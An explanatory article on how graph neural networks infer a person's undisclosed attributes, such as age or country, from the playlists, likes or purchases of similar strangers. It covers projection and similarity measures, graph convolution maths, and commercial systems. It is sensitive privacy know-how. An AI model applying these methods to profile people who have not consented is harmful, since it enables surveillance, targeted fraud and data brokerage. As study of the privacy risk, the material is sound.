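# How graph neural networks infer one user's private attributes from other users' data

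## Users, items and undisclosed attributes

Attribute inference is the prediction of a personal attribute, such as age or country, that someone has not disclosed. A listener on a music streaming service might leave both off her profile but keep a dozen playlists public. Some of her songs also appear on the playlists of strangers, some of whom disclose their age and country. Anyone who can see the playlists can find the strangers whose music most resembles hers and guess that her age and country are like the ones they disclosed. *From Beats to Breaches* (Cecconello, Conti and colleagues, 2026) describes a predictor of this sort for Spotify, built with a type of neural network that follows links between playlists with songs in common.

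The listener is the target user, the person whose undisclosed attribute somebody wants to predict. The strangers who state their age are labelled users, meaning that whoever trains the model knows their value for that attribute. Both terms depend on the attribute, so a person who publishes her country and hides her age is a labelled user for country and a target user for age. Labels can also come from outside the platform. *All of Me* (Tricomi, Pajola and colleagues, 2024) took its labels from an online survey that asked 739 Spotify users about themselves.

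The method has data to work with because people disclose their tastes far more often than their attributes. Chaabane, Acs and Kaafar (2012), in *You Are What You Like! Information Leakage Through Users' Interests*, examined 494,392 randomly selected Facebook profiles and found that 57% publicly showed at least one interest, such as a favourite band, while only 23% showed a current city and 6% a birth date. They suggest that the gap may be partly because Facebook made interests public by default at the time, and partly because people are more willing to reveal what they like.

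### Graphs and homophily

In mathematics, a graph is a set of nodes with links between some of them. Playlist data can be represented as a graph in which every user and every song is a node, and each user is linked to the songs they put on playlists. This is called a user-item graph, and it can also represent purchases, app reviews or liked pages. In *A Survey on Privacy in Graph Neural Networks*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) describe the data behind recommender systems, the programs that suggest a next song or purchase, as this kind of graph.

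A user-item graph links people only to items, so two listeners who share a song are two steps apart, with the song between them. A user-similarity graph leaves out the items and directly links people, or records such as their playlists, when they share items or have similar features. These links are called similarity edges. Unlike a friendship, a similarity edge doesn't require either person's agreement, and usually neither knows it exists.

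Such links help with prediction only if linked people tend to have the same value of the attribute. This tendency is called homophily. For a single user, it is measured by h, the share of her links that go to users with the same value. If she lives in Brazil and so do seven of her ten neighbours, h is 0.7 for country.

When an attribute value is common, many links will join two users who share it just by chance. In *To join or not to join* (2009), Zheleva and Getoor studied the Facebook friendships of 1,598 first-year students at a small college, and 49.9% of the links joined two students of the same gender. Men and women were about equally numerous, so links drawn at random would have matched about as often.

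Mislove, Viswanath and colleagues (2010), in *You Are Who You Know*, correct for this with a ratio they call affinity:

affinity = S / E, with E = Σ Tᵢ(Tᵢ − 1) / (U(U − 1))

Here S is the share of links whose two ends have the same value, U is the number of users, and Tᵢ is the number of users with value i. E is the chance that two users picked at random have the same value. The college friendships have an affinity of about 1 for gender, meaning no homophily. In a Facebook network of New Orleans residents, Mislove and his co-authors measured an affinity of 1.86 for political views, 2.87 for hometown and 53.2 for high school. The high school figure is so large partly because the data include many high schools, which makes a chance match rare and E tiny.

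### What the neural network adds

A neural network is a function with many adjustable weights. To train one on labelled examples, a programmer feeds it a record, such as the features of one person's playlists, compares the output with the known answer, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. After many repetitions, the weights encode patterns linking records to answers, and the network can produce an answer for an unlabelled record.

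An ordinary neural network processes each person's record separately. A graph neural network (GNN) takes in the whole graph. For each node, it computes a representation, a list of numbers, by combining the node's own features with its neighbours' representations. It then repeats this step, and each round is called a graph convolution. After two rounds, a node's representation depends on nodes up to two links away, and each further round adds one more link. In a graph of playlists that share songs, the output for a listener therefore depends on the playlists of people she has never met.

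In the usual design, the network passes neighbours' features, such as the tempo or release years of their songs, along the links. The neighbours' ages and countries, where known, are instead used as labels to adjust the weights during training.

### Who makes the prediction

*Attribute Inference Attacks in Online Social Networks* (Gong and Liu, 2018) lists parties with a motive to infer users' private attributes. The platform and its advertisers want to target advertisements. Data brokers sell the inferred attributes to banks, insurers and others. Surveillance agencies can use them to identify people and monitor their activities. A criminal who knows someone's employer and home town can write a more convincing fraudulent email, or answer the personal questions that some sites ask when a user has lost a password. Forensic investigators also have a motive, according to the review *What demographic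 attributes do our digital footprints reveal?*, since they may need to establish who is behind an account used for harassment.

For the technical question, a party's access matters more than its aims. A party may hold the graph, meaning that it has the records of many users, knows the attribute for some of them, and trains its own model. The platform holds the graph automatically and has the most complete data. A broker or criminal can assemble a less complete one from public profiles, and Gong and Liu model an attacker who uses only public information. Such a party does not break into any system, and its ability to infer the target's age is limited only by how well the data predict age.

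An outsider has no graph of that kind and can only query a model that somebody else trained. Security researchers call this black-box access, as opposed to white-box access, where the attacker can also inspect the model's internal parameters. *Inference Attacks Against Graph Generative Diffusion Models* (2026) describes the typical black-box case as a public or commercial interface that returns only a model's outputs. The outsider hopes these outputs reveal something about the data behind the model. *Auditing Privacy Risks in LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks* (2026) tests whether GNNs combined with large language models leak three things: whether two nodes are linked, a node's label, and whether a node was in the training data.

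In work on outsiders, "attribute inference" often has a narrow sense, which Zhang and his co-authors define as reconstructing the missing part of a record using access to a trained model. The broader sense is predicting an undisclosed attribute by any means, which includes predictions made by the graph holder. A success rate measured in one setting is little guide to the other.

### A short history

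The idea is older than GNNs and began with data about friends. Mislove and colleagues took the Facebook friendships of 1,220 undergraduates at Rice University, assumed that 20% of the students had revealed their residential college or year of entry, and inferred the same attribute for the rest with over 80% accuracy. Their method looked for tightly knit groups around the students whose attributes were known. In the slides for their conference talk, they called what our friends reveal about us "implicit data".

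The same method failed completely on the students' major. Measured by affinity, friends were more alike in major than in year of entry (2.33 against 1.97), but the 52 majors did not form clusters in the network, whereas each entering class did. The method needed people with the same value to form a cluster, as well as a raised chance that two friends match. These results are also dated because the friendship data come from 2008, when Facebook by default let members of a university network see one another's friend lists.

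Chaabane and colleagues then turned to behaviour, ignoring friendships and using only the music that people said they liked. Their work is the direct precursor of the playlist case. They matched each liked artist to its Wikipedia categories, so that a fan of a song and a fan of its singer would count as similar. They then found each user's nearest "interest neighbors" among those who disclosed the attribute, and guessed the most common value among those neighbours. In their example, a user likes the Lebanese singer Fadl Shaker, but the guess is Egypt because three of the five nearest neighbours are from Egypt and two are from Lebanon.

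On public Facebook profiles, this plain vote among strangers, though crude by present standards, got the country right for 60% of users. The test covered only the ten most common countries, and always naming the most common one would have been right for 41%. For age, the vote was right for 49% of users and the most common answer for 26%, but so few people disclosed their age that the test sample had only 105 profiles.

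In 2013 Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel showed how much a person's own likes reveal, even without data about their friends. *Ability Tests Measure Personality, Personality Tests Measure Ability* describes how they condensed a table of 55,000 possible Facebook likes into 100 numbers per person and used those to predict a range of personal characteristics. The Register (2013) quoted their warning that such predictions can be made about large numbers of people "without obtaining their individual consent and without them noticing". Facebook replied, correctly, that predicting attributes from public information was nothing new. Gong and Liu later combined friends and behaviour in one graph of 1.1 million Google+ users.

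GNNs then replaced voting and community detection as methods for inferring attributes. Zhang and colleagues describe an experiment by Duddu and co-workers on Facebook and LastFM networks in which some users disclosed their gender and location. A classifier trained on those users' GNN representations then predicted the same attributes for other users. The 2026 Spotify predictor also uses a GNN.

### People in general and particular neighbours

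These methods all use other people's data, but in two different ways that are often confused.

Single-user inference predicts the target's attribute from the target's own record, using a model trained on other people. Tricomi and colleagues give the example that older listeners may lean towards Frank Sinatra and teenagers towards Billie Eilish. A model that has learned this pattern will predict a higher age for a playlist full of Sinatra, regardless of who else has a similar playlist. The likes study worked this way. It needed training data from many people, but removing any one of them would hardly change the prediction.

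Cross-user inference also uses the records or attributes of the particular users linked to the target. The vote among interest neighbours depends entirely on those users, with no general rule connecting music to age, so replacing them can change the answer. Altering the linked users' records while keeping the weights and the target's own record fixed tests whether a trained model uses cross-user inference. If the prediction changes, the model is using the other users' data, because single-user inference would give the same prediction.

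A GNN uses other users' data in two ways. It learns its weights from the labelled population, and when it makes a prediction it also takes in the features of the target's neighbours. A high score for a GNN is therefore weak evidence that the neighbours' features help until someone compares it with a similar model that sees one person at a time. Cecconello and colleagues make this comparison for playlists, against models that "still isolate each user".

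Even if shared items reveal an attribute, linking the people who share them may not be the best way to infer it. Zheleva and Getoor tested something close to this on the photo site Flickr, with 9,179 users from 55 countries, half of whom they treated as hiding their country. Guessing the most common country overall for every user was right 27.7% of the time. Guessing the most common country among each user's friends was right 28.4% of the time, barely better, but a classifier given each user's complete list of friends reached 56.5%.

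They then used membership of Flickr's interest groups in two ways. Treating the groups as features of the user's own record gave an accuracy of 63.5%, which rose to 83.6% for the roughly half of hidden users who belonged to groups drawn mostly from one country. Linking everyone who shared a group and running the friend-list classifier on those links gave an accuracy of only 46.3%. Accuracy was lower because the average user went from 142 friends to 7,239 neighbours, out of a possible 9,178, so knowing a user's neighbours gave almost no information about where that user lived.

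## How shared items become links between users

Linking everyone who shared a group was only one way to build a graph from the Flickr memberships. A GNN passes data along the links it is given, so the linking rule determines whose data can be used to infer another user's attributes.

### Counting shared items

The starting point is a table B with a row for each user and a column for each item. An entry is 1 if the user liked, bought or played the item, and 0 otherwise. Take five listeners and four songs:

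| | p | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| U2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| U3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| U4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| U5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Song p is a hit that all five have. To count what two listeners share, multiply their rows entry by entry and add up the results. For U2 and U5 this gives 1×1 + 1×0 + 1×1 + 0×1 = 2, for songs p and b. A matrix product does the same for every pair at once:

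P = B Bᵀ

Bᵀ is B with its rows and columns swapped. The entry Pᵤᵥ is the number of items that users u and v share, and the diagonal entry Pᵤᵤ is the number of items u has. Network scientists call the step from B to P a projection. They often set the diagonal to zero so that no user is their own neighbour.

An edge links users u and v if their count Pᵤᵥ is at least a threshold τ. With τ = 1, the hit alone links all ten pairs of listeners, so the graph contains no information about who resembles whom. With τ = 2, five edges remain: U1–U2, U1–U3, U2–U3, U2–U5 and U4–U5. Because the hit adds one to every count, a threshold of two requires at least one shared song besides the hit.

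One very popular item can link most pairs of users, which makes the links less informative. If any two users with an item in common are linked, an item with k users creates k(k − 1)/2 links, so its contribution grows roughly with the square of its popularity. *The Impact of Projection and Backboning on Network Topologies* (Coscia and Rossi, 2019) examines 3,853 Twitter users who had posted URLs from 19,108 web domains. The average domain had 9 sharers and the most popular had about 3,000. Under this rule, the most popular domain alone would link about 4.5 million of the 7.4 million possible pairs.

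The textbook *The Atlas for the Aspiring Network Scientist* (2021) uses the word "hairball" for the dense network that can result from linking nodes through shared items. Its example links websites instead of people, joining two sites whenever the same Twitter user had posted both. About 175,000 links between users and sites became 5.3 million links between sites, and more than four million of those each depended on a single user.

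### Alternatives to the raw count

Raw counts also favour people with long lists, since someone with thousands of songs will share a few with almost anyone. Two common measures correct for this by dividing by list length. Writing nᵤ for the number of items user u has:

Jaccard(u, v) = Pᵤᵥ / (nᵤ + nᵥ − Pᵤᵥ)

cosine(u, v) = Pᵤᵥ / √(nᵤ nᵥ)

The Jaccard index is the number of items two users share divided by the number of items that at least one of them has. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) uses it to compare users' histories in simulated recommender systems. Cosine similarity treats each row of B as an arrow and measures how closely two arrows point the same way. It also works on tables that hold play counts instead of zeros and ones. Both measures run from 0 to 1 here.

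Neither one accounts for how popular the shared items are. For that, a third measure gives each shared item i a smaller weight the more users it has, where kᵢ is its number of users:

discounted(u, v) = Σ 1 / (kᵢ − 1), summed over the shared items

The network scientist Mark Newman devised this weighting for scientific papers, reasoning that the only two authors of a paper know each other better than two people among a thousand co-authors. *Using tf-idf as an edge weighting scheme in user-object bipartite networks* (2013) applies a similar discount from text search. Standard tf-idf multiplies an item's weight by the logarithm of the ratio of total users to kᵢ. An item that every user has gets a weight of zero, which would remove the hit p altogether.

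For the five listeners, the measures come out as follows:

| Pairs | Shared songs | Count | Jaccard | Cosine | Discounted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| U1–U3 | p, a | 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| U1–U2, U2–U3 | p, a | 2 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| U4–U5 | p, c | 2 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 1.25 |
| U2–U5 | p, b | 2 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 1.25 |
| U1–U4, U3–U4 | p | 1 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| U1–U5, U2–U4, U3–U5 | p | 1 | 0.25 | 0.41 | 0.25 |

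All of them rank the five pairs that share only the hit last, but they disagree about U2–U5, which is the weakest remaining edge by Jaccard and cosine and joint strongest once popular songs count for less. In real data, too, measures agree in some cases and disagree in others. On its network of websites, *The Atlas for the Aspiring Network Scientist* reports a correlation above 0.94 between Jaccard and cosine weights, so choosing between those two hardly matters. Two other measures, both based on random walks through the network, had a correlation of −0.7.

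### Deciding which pairs to keep

With any measure, the builder must choose a cut-off. Coscia and Rossi warn that one fixed threshold can remove every link from some parts of a network and none from others. A common alternative is to link each user to the k most similar others, as the recommender *COHESION* (2025) does with cosine similarity.

Linking each user to the k most similar users gives everyone neighbours, even people who resemble nobody. Among the five listeners, with k = 2 and Jaccard similarity, U4's closest match is U5. U1 and U3 tie for second, and one of them becomes a neighbour even though they share only the hit with U4. The links can also be one-sided. With k = 1, U2's nearest neighbour is either U1 or U3, but those two are nearest to each other.

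In *Similar Users-Augmented Interest Network*, Chen and Huang (2026) tested whether data from similar users helps predict if a user will click on an item. They added to each user's history the histories of the K most similar users, or neighbours, and scored models by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random clicked item above a random unclicked one. One existing model improved from 0.8833 to 0.8854 with two neighbours, then declined. Another fell from 0.8856 with no neighbours to 0.8785 with four. When Chen and Huang dropped neighbours below a suitable similarity threshold, the second model did better than it had with no neighbours. The study predicted clicks, but neighbours who aren't very similar to a user would add noise to guesses about age or country too.

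A statistical test is stricter. *backbone* (2019) presents a software package of tests that account for how many items each user has and how many users each item has. These tests can be pictured as generating many random tables with the same totals, then keeping an edge only if the real overlap is larger than nearly all the random ones. In the five-listener example, all five people have p in every such table, so sharing p can never make a pair look unusual.

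### What makes an edge informative

A shared item is better evidence of a link between two users when few other users share it. *backbone* gives the example of two legislators who are the only sponsors of an unpopular bill. Their joint sponsorship is better evidence of a political relationship than joint sponsorship of a bill with many sponsors.

For attribute inference, however, an item must also correlate with the attribute. Suppose U1, U2 and U3 live in Brazil, and U4 and U5 in Norway. Song p links all ten pairs, and four of them match on country. Pairs picked at random match at the same rate, so the affinity, which is the ratio of the two rates, is 1 and the links don't help infer country. All three of song a's links match. Discounting by popularity gives the links from songs b and c the same weight because each song has two listeners, but c links two Norwegians while b links a Brazilian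 to a Norwegian. In the graph with a threshold of two, four of the five edges match on country, so the affinity is 0.8 / 0.4 = 2.

If U5's country is hidden, a plain vote between its neighbours, U2 in Brazil and U4 in Norway, is tied, and so is a vote weighted by the discounted measure. Jaccard weights favour U4 by 0.67 to 0.50 and correctly predict Norway. The prediction can therefore depend on which measure is chosen before any neural network is trained, though five invented listeners can't show which measure is better in general. The best measure also varies by attribute. A song known only in Brazil may be excellent evidence of a listener's country but no evidence of their age.

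A projection discards the information needed to make this distinction. U1–U2 and U2–U5 both have a count of 2, and P does not record that one link comes from song a and the other from song b. *How to project a bipartite network?* (2007) states that a projection is "always less informative" than the original network. For this reason, *backbone* (2022), a later paper on the same software, warns against filtering a projection by its edge weights alone.

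Projection also makes evidence look more plentiful than it is. The triangle U1–U2–U3 comes from one song, so its three edges show only that these three people all have song a. As *backbone* notes, even a random table of users and items produces a highly clustered projection, because every item links all its users to one another.

The number of items each person shows matters as well. If two users pick nᵤ and nᵥ items at random from a catalogue of N equally popular ones, they will share nᵤnᵥ/N on average. In Coscia and Rossi's Twitter data, the average user had posted links to 45 domains and the most prolific to 1,284. By this formula, two average users would share about 0.1 domains by chance, and the most prolific user would share about 3 with an average one. Three domains in common would therefore be striking for the first pair and unremarkable for the second. (Real overlaps would be larger,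 since some domains are far more popular than others.)

Very short lists cause the opposite problem. U1 and U3 list the same two songs, so their Jaccard score is 1, the same as for two listeners with identical lists of 200. A listener who shows only one song cannot have any edges when the threshold is two shared songs.

### Links without contact

B does not record whether two people know each other. Coscia and Rossi distinguish several things a projected link can mean. A link between co-authors of a paper reflects an existing working relationship. A link between people who attended the same event means a relationship is more likely. A link between people with the same tastes shows only that they are similar. Links from shared songs, apps or purchases are of this last kind, so they can join people who have had no contact.

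One user's action can create a new link between two users. If U4 adds song b, then U2 and U4 share two songs and an edge joins them, although U2 has done nothing new. Some methods don't need shared items. Chen and Huang compare vectors that a neural network computes from each user's history, and two histories with no items in common can produce similar vectors.

### Users, records and paths through items

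The nodes can also be records. In the Spotify study, Cecconello and colleagues link two playlists if they share at least one song. Shopping orders or listening sessions could also be nodes.

Splitting a person's data into several records changes the links. Suppose U2 keeps songs p and a on one playlist and b on another, while everyone else has a single playlist. With a threshold of two shared songs, U2's first playlist still links to U1 and U3, but the link to U5 disappears because it depended on counting p and b together. Splitting can help, since a parent's bedtime playlist can link to other bedtime playlists without the parent's party music diluting the match. But shorter lists overlap less often, and predicting something about the person requires combining several nodes. Two playlists by the same person may also link to each other, and those links bring in no other user's data.

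A builder can also skip the projection and run the GNN on the user-item graph itself, where users influence one another along two-step paths through items. How strong that influence is depends on the network's update rule. In He, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *LightGCN*, the rule is simple enough to work out by hand. Each step replaces a node's vector with the sum of its neighbours' vectors, each divided by the square root of the product of the two nodes' numbers of links. Applying the rule twice gives the weight of user v's vector in user u's:

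w(u, v) = 1/√(nᵤ nᵥ) × Σ 1/kᵢ, summed over the shared items

This is cosine similarity with less weight on popular items. For the five listeners it gives 0.29 for U4–U5, 0.27 for U1–U3, 0.23 for U2–U5 and 0.22 for U1–U2. Pairs that share only the hit keep a weight of 0.08 or 0.10 because no threshold removes them.

A direct edge between two users carries data from one to the other in one step instead of two, and the builder can delete it or change its weight without affecting any other pair. In the two-step version, the data pass through the item's node, which blends the data of all the item's users, so a listener receives the same blend from song p no matter which of its other fans resemble her. Direct edges take more storage, because there can be far more pairs than entries in B.

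### Similarity graphs in commercial use

Meta has published the most detailed account of a working user-similarity graph. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *RankGraph*, describe a graph that spans several of the company's products, with edges weighted by clicks, likes and shares, from which engineers can extract a graph of users alone. Meta uses the system to pick candidate posts and advertisements. A successor, described by Wu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *RankGraph-2*, links two users if they have engaged with at least a set number of the same items in the past 24 hours. The weight of the edge is

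w(u, v) = ln Σ wᵤᵢ wᵥᵢ, summed over the shared items

where wᵤᵢ is a preset value for the type of engagement, such as a like or a purchase. The logarithm keeps very active users from dominating. The links come from engagement data only, with no use of friendships.

Without pruning, the graph would have hundreds of trillions of edges. Meta keeps user-to-user edges for only about 100 million users, chosen by business value, and keeps only the heaviest edges at each node. That leaves hundreds of billions of edges of all types, and Meta rebuilds the whole graph every three hours. It explicitly corrects for popularity only in links between items. A viral post therefore counts in full toward links between users, which are pruned using the threshold and the cap.

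The neighbours that the GNN uses for a user can include people who share no items with that user. For each user, the system simulates random walks through the graph and keeps the 50 users and 50 items that rank highest in these walks, some of them several steps away. For users without user-to-user edges, it chooses neighbours whose vectors from earlier training runs are similar to theirs.

Wu and colleagues tested the value of direct links by measuring how well user vectors predicted what 100,000 sampled users engaged with the next day. With user-item edges alone, recall among the top five results was 0.052. Adding user-to-user edges more than doubled it to 0.115, even though the graph already connected users indirectly through shared items. Adding item-to-item edges as well raised it to 0.143. They reported no attempt to predict undisclosed attributes. But each user's features include demographics,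 and a user's vector combines her own features with those of her neighbours, so it depends partly on the demographics of strangers.

The links also affect what people see. The system sorts users into 250,000 clusters and keeps a running list of items that each cluster's active members have just engaged with. Each user gets recommendations from her cluster's list. In a 14-day trial on one of Meta's surfaces, this raised the click rate by 0.40%. *Creator-Side Recommender System* (2025) uses the term "user-to-user-to-item retrieval" for the general method of finding similar users and then retrieving their items.

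Pinterest users save images, called Pins, to themed collections called boards. *OmniSage* (Badrinath, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a graph that links each Pin to the boards that contain it, and links two Pins when a user who was viewing one went on to engage with the other. The graph has 3.5 billion Pins, 2.1 billion boards and no nodes for users. To limit the number of links on popular nodes, Pinterest keeps a random sample of d^0.86 links from a node with d links, so a Pin on a million boards keeps about 145,000. Nodes with few links keep them all.

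In *Embedding Items at Scale*, Makeev, Matveev and colleagues (2026) tested several kinds of graph at the Russian company Yandex. For its online shop, one graph linked users to the products they clicked, liked or ordered, and another linked products to the carts and orders that contained them. In the second graph, they capped the links per node at several thousand and dropped carts whose contents were too mixed. They used these graphs only to learn a vector for each item. The recommender then read the user's own history, so it did not use any particular neighbour's data at that stage.

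Vectors learned without a graph improved ranking on the shop's discovery page by 1.24%, against 0.79% for the best graph-based vectors, and the result was similar for music. The graph helped only on a small grocery dataset with 3,315 users. Makeev and colleagues conclude that a separate graph stage is useful when training data are scarce but not worthwhile when they are plentiful. Attribute inference may often be closer to the scarce case, because few people disclose the attribute.

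## How graph convolution carries one user's data into another's prediction

Each layer of a GNN applies two functions to every node. The first condenses the neighbours' representations into one list of numbers, and the second merges that list with the node's own representation:

zᵥ⁽ᵏ⁾ = COMBINE( zᵥ⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾, AGGREGATE { zᵤ⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾ : u ∈ N(v) } )

Here zᵥ⁽ᵏ⁾ is the representation of node v after k layers, and N(v) is the set of v's neighbours. The initial representation, zᵥ⁽⁰⁾, consists of v's own features, such as the average tempo of a listener's songs. AGGREGATE must give the same result whatever the order of the neighbours, so it is usually a sum, an average or a maximum. *The Heterophilic Graph Learning Handbook* (Luan, Hua and colleagues, 2024) describes most graph models as versions of this update with different choices for the two functions.

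### The graph convolutional network

Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, folded both functions into one weighted average. Their graph convolutional network (GCN) uses this rule:

Z⁽ᵏ⁾ = σ( Â Z⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾ W⁽ᵏ⁾ ), with Â = D̃^(−1/2) (A + I) D̃^(−1/2)

- Z⁽ᵏ⁾ is a table with one row per node, holding the representations after k layers. Z⁽⁰⁾ is X, the table of features.
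- A is the adjacency matrix. Its entry for two nodes is 1 (or the weight of the edge) if a link joins them, and 0 otherwise.
- I is the identity matrix. Adding it links every node to itself, so that a node's own representation enters the average.
- D̃ is a diagonal matrix that holds each node's number of links plus one.
- W⁽ᵏ⁾ is the table of learned weights for layer k, the same for every node.
- σ is a simple nonlinear function, usually one that replaces negative numbers with zero.

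Each layer does this averaging by multiplying the node representations by Â, the normalised adjacency matrix. Neighbour u enters v's new representation with weight 1/√((dᵥ + 1)(dᵤ + 1)), where dᵥ and dᵤ are the numbers of links v and u have, so a neighbour with many links counts for less. After the last layer, the softmax function turns each node's numbers into probabilities that add up to 1, one for each value of the attribute.

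Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Simplifying Graph Convolutional Networks*, removed σ between the layers. The weight tables then multiply together into a single table Θ, and the K averaging steps become a power of Â:

Ŷ = softmax( Âᴷ X Θ )

Ŷ is the table of predicted probabilities. Âᴷ X has no learned parameters, so a programmer can compute the smoothed features once and fit Θ by ordinary logistic regression. This simple graph convolution (SGC) was about as accurate as a GCN on citation and social networks and did well at predicting users' locations. Cecconello and colleagues use it as the graph component of their Spotify predictor.

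### The five listeners again

With a threshold of two shared songs, the links among the five listeners are U1–U2, U1–U3, U2–U3, U2–U5 and U4–U5. Suppose that U1 now hides her country. Listeners from Brazil start with a score of +1, those from Norway with −1, and those whose country is unknown with 0. At each step, a listener's score becomes the plain average of her own score and her neighbours' scores, with no learned weights yet.

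| | Start | 1 step | 2 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U1 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.20 |
| U2 | +1 | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| U3 | +1 | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.20 |
| U4 | −1 | −1.00 | −0.67 | 0.01 |
| U5 | −1 | −0.33 | −0.36 | 0.06 |

After one step, U1's score is (0 + 1 + 1)/3 = 2/3, which points to Brazil. (With the GCN's weights it would be 0.62, because U2 has one more link than U3 and so gets less weight.) After two steps, U1's score falls to about 0.53. U1 has no link to U5, but U5's country entered U2's average in the first step and U1's in the second, with a weight of 1/3 × 1/4 = 1/12. If U5 lived in Brazil, U1's score after two steps would be 0.69. U4 is three hops from U1 and doesn't affect her score until the third step. In general, a network with k layers uses data from users up to k hops away.

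If one shared song were enough to link two listeners, the hit song would link everyone, and every listener's average would be (0 + 1 + 1 − 1 − 1)/5 = 0 after one step.

### Three routes for other users' data

The example passes neighbours' known attributes, here their countries, along the links, whereas most GNNs pass neighbours' features. Other users' data can also enter a prediction by a third route, the learned weights.

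The model learns its weights Θ from all labelled users. For example, training might set Θ so that the model predicts Brazil when a user's share of Portuguese-language songs is above 0.4. This rule applies to every user, including those without links, and single-user inference uses it alone.

Graph convolution uses neighbours' features at prediction time. Suppose the share is 0.2 for U1, 0.6 for U2 and 0.7 for U3. From U1's own share, the rule predicts Norway. One step of plain averaging of the three shares raises hers to 0.5, and the same rule then predicts Brazil. The calculation doesn't use U2's or U3's country, so neighbours who disclose no attributes can still change the prediction.

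A vote among neighbours uses the neighbours' known attributes, as does the table of scores above. A plain GCN uses them only as training labels, so they affect the target's prediction indirectly. A target who shares neighbours with a labelled user has a partly similar representation and tends to get a similar prediction. A programmer can also add known attributes to the features, as with users' demographics in Meta's graph, and they then travel along the links like any other feature.

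Kipf and Welling ran tests that partly separate these routes. Their Cora dataset has 2,708 research papers on seven topics, linked by citations, with 140 labelled papers for training. An ordinary neural network that used only each paper's own words got 55.1% of topics right. Spreading the known topics along the citations, without using the words, got 68.0%. The GCN, which used both words and links, got 81.5%. On Pubmed, a larger citation dataset, the network that used only words did better than spreading topics (71.4% against 63.0%), and the GCN again did best, at 79.0%. Authors choose citations deliberately, so these figures are weak evidence of how much a shared song would add.

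Links can be informative even without learned weights. Kipf and Welling ran a three-layer GCN with random weights on the social network of a 34-member karate club, giving it only the links between members. Its representations grouped members by community about as well as those of DeepWalk, which requires training.

The cleanest comparison is between two models that differ only in whether they use the links. Luan and colleagues point out that a two-layer GCN without Â is an ordinary two-layer neural network, and a one-layer SGC without Â is logistic regression.

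### When the target is in the training graph

Kipf and Welling trained their network on the labels of only 140 papers but the features of all 2,708, including the papers whose topics they then predicted. This is transductive learning. In inductive learning, the network receives the target's data only after training.

In the transductive case, the target's own data helps set the weights. To train on U2, who discloses her country, the network computes U2's average, and U1's record makes up a quarter of it. *Deeper Insights into Graph Convolutional Networks for Semi-Supervised Learning* (2018) describes this as mixing the features of unlabelled nodes with those of nearby labelled nodes. If U1 hides her country, she is removed from the labels, but her songs remain in the training data. Cecconello and colleagues' graph has a node for every user's playlists, including the targets'.

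The distinction also affects how to interpret reported accuracy. A transductive test measures how well a platform or broker can predict attributes for people already in its graph. The result may be too optimistic for people who join later, because their records were not used to fit the weights. If U1 deletes her links after training, her neighbours' features no longer enter her prediction, but the weights that her songs helped to set don't change until someone retrains the model.

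### Why averaging helps

Averaging helps because it partly cancels out individual differences but preserves what a group has in common. Suppose an attribute has two equally common values, and a single feature is normally distributed with standard deviation s around a mean of +m in one group and −m in the other. Guessing a person's group from the sign of their own feature is right with probability Φ(m/s), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x. With m = 0.5 and s = 1, that is about 69%.

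Now take a target in the +m group and average the feature over her d neighbours instead. Each neighbour belongs to her group with probability h, so the average has

mean = hm − (1 − h)m = (2h − 1)m

variance = (s² + 4h(1 − h)m²) / d

The second term in the variance comes from not knowing which group a neighbour belongs to. A neighbour's group average is +m with probability h and −m otherwise, so its variance is m² − (2h − 1)²m² = 4h(1 − h)m².

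With d = 16 and h = 0.75, the mean falls from 0.5 to 0.25, but the standard deviation falls much more, from 1 to 0.27. The sign of the neighbours' average is therefore right about 82% of the time. Combining it with the target's own feature in the best proportions raises the accuracy to about 85%. At h = 0.5 the mean is zero for both groups, so the neighbours add no information, however many there are.

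The value h = 0.5 is special only because there are two equally common groups. With C equally common groups, and mismatched links spread evenly among them, averaging multiplies the gap between any two groups by (Ch − 1)/(C − 1). For ten countries and h = 0.5, 44% of the gap remains. The neighbours become useless at h = 0.1, where people match at the rate expected by chance and affinity equals 1.

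The calculation assumes that the neighbours' quirks are independent, which is doubtful in a user-similarity graph, since people linked because they share songs will also share some quirks. If any two neighbours' quirks had a correlation of 0.2, the variance due to quirks would be 1/4 instead of 1/16, and accuracy would fall from 82% to 69%, the same as from the target's own record alone.

### Proofs on random graphs

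Theorists study this effect with the contextual stochastic block model, which generates artificial graphs. It assigns each node to a group, links two nodes with probability p if they share a group and q otherwise, and draws each node's features from a bell curve centred on its group's average. With two groups of equal size, h = p/(p + q), so the factor 2h − 1 equals (p − q)/(p + q).

Baranwal, Fountoulakis and Jagannath (2021), in *Graph Convolution for Semi-Supervised Classification*, proved that averaging on such graphs pulls the group averages together by this factor and divides the variance by roughly D, the average number of links. As a result, a linear classifier can separate groups whose averages are about √D times closer together, or about ten times closer with 100 links per node. The proof assumes that D grows with the size of the graph and that p and q are clearly different. Averaging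 can make classification worse if the links are very noisy and the features are already clear.

They also proved that the learned weights work on new graphs. A classifier trained on one random graph makes almost no errors on a separate one with a different size and values of p and q, as long as the features follow the same distribution and the groups are far enough apart. In this model, then, a party could learn weights from one set of users and apply them to targets outside the training graph, using the features of those targets' neighbours.

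Averaging raw features over neighbours can hide differences between groups that a straight line cannot separate. Suppose Brazilian listeners favour either very fast or very slow songs, and Norwegians favour medium tempos but either very loud or very quiet songs. If a network averages these features over many neighbours, both groups come out medium on both measures. *Effects of Graph Convolutions in Multi-layer Networks* (Baranwal, Fountoulakis and Jagannath, 2022) showed that averaging in the first layer badly hurts accuracy on such data. Averaging in the second or third layer helps, because the first layer has by then turned "very fast or very slow" into a single signal. SGC averages the raw features, so it needs suitable features prepared in advance.

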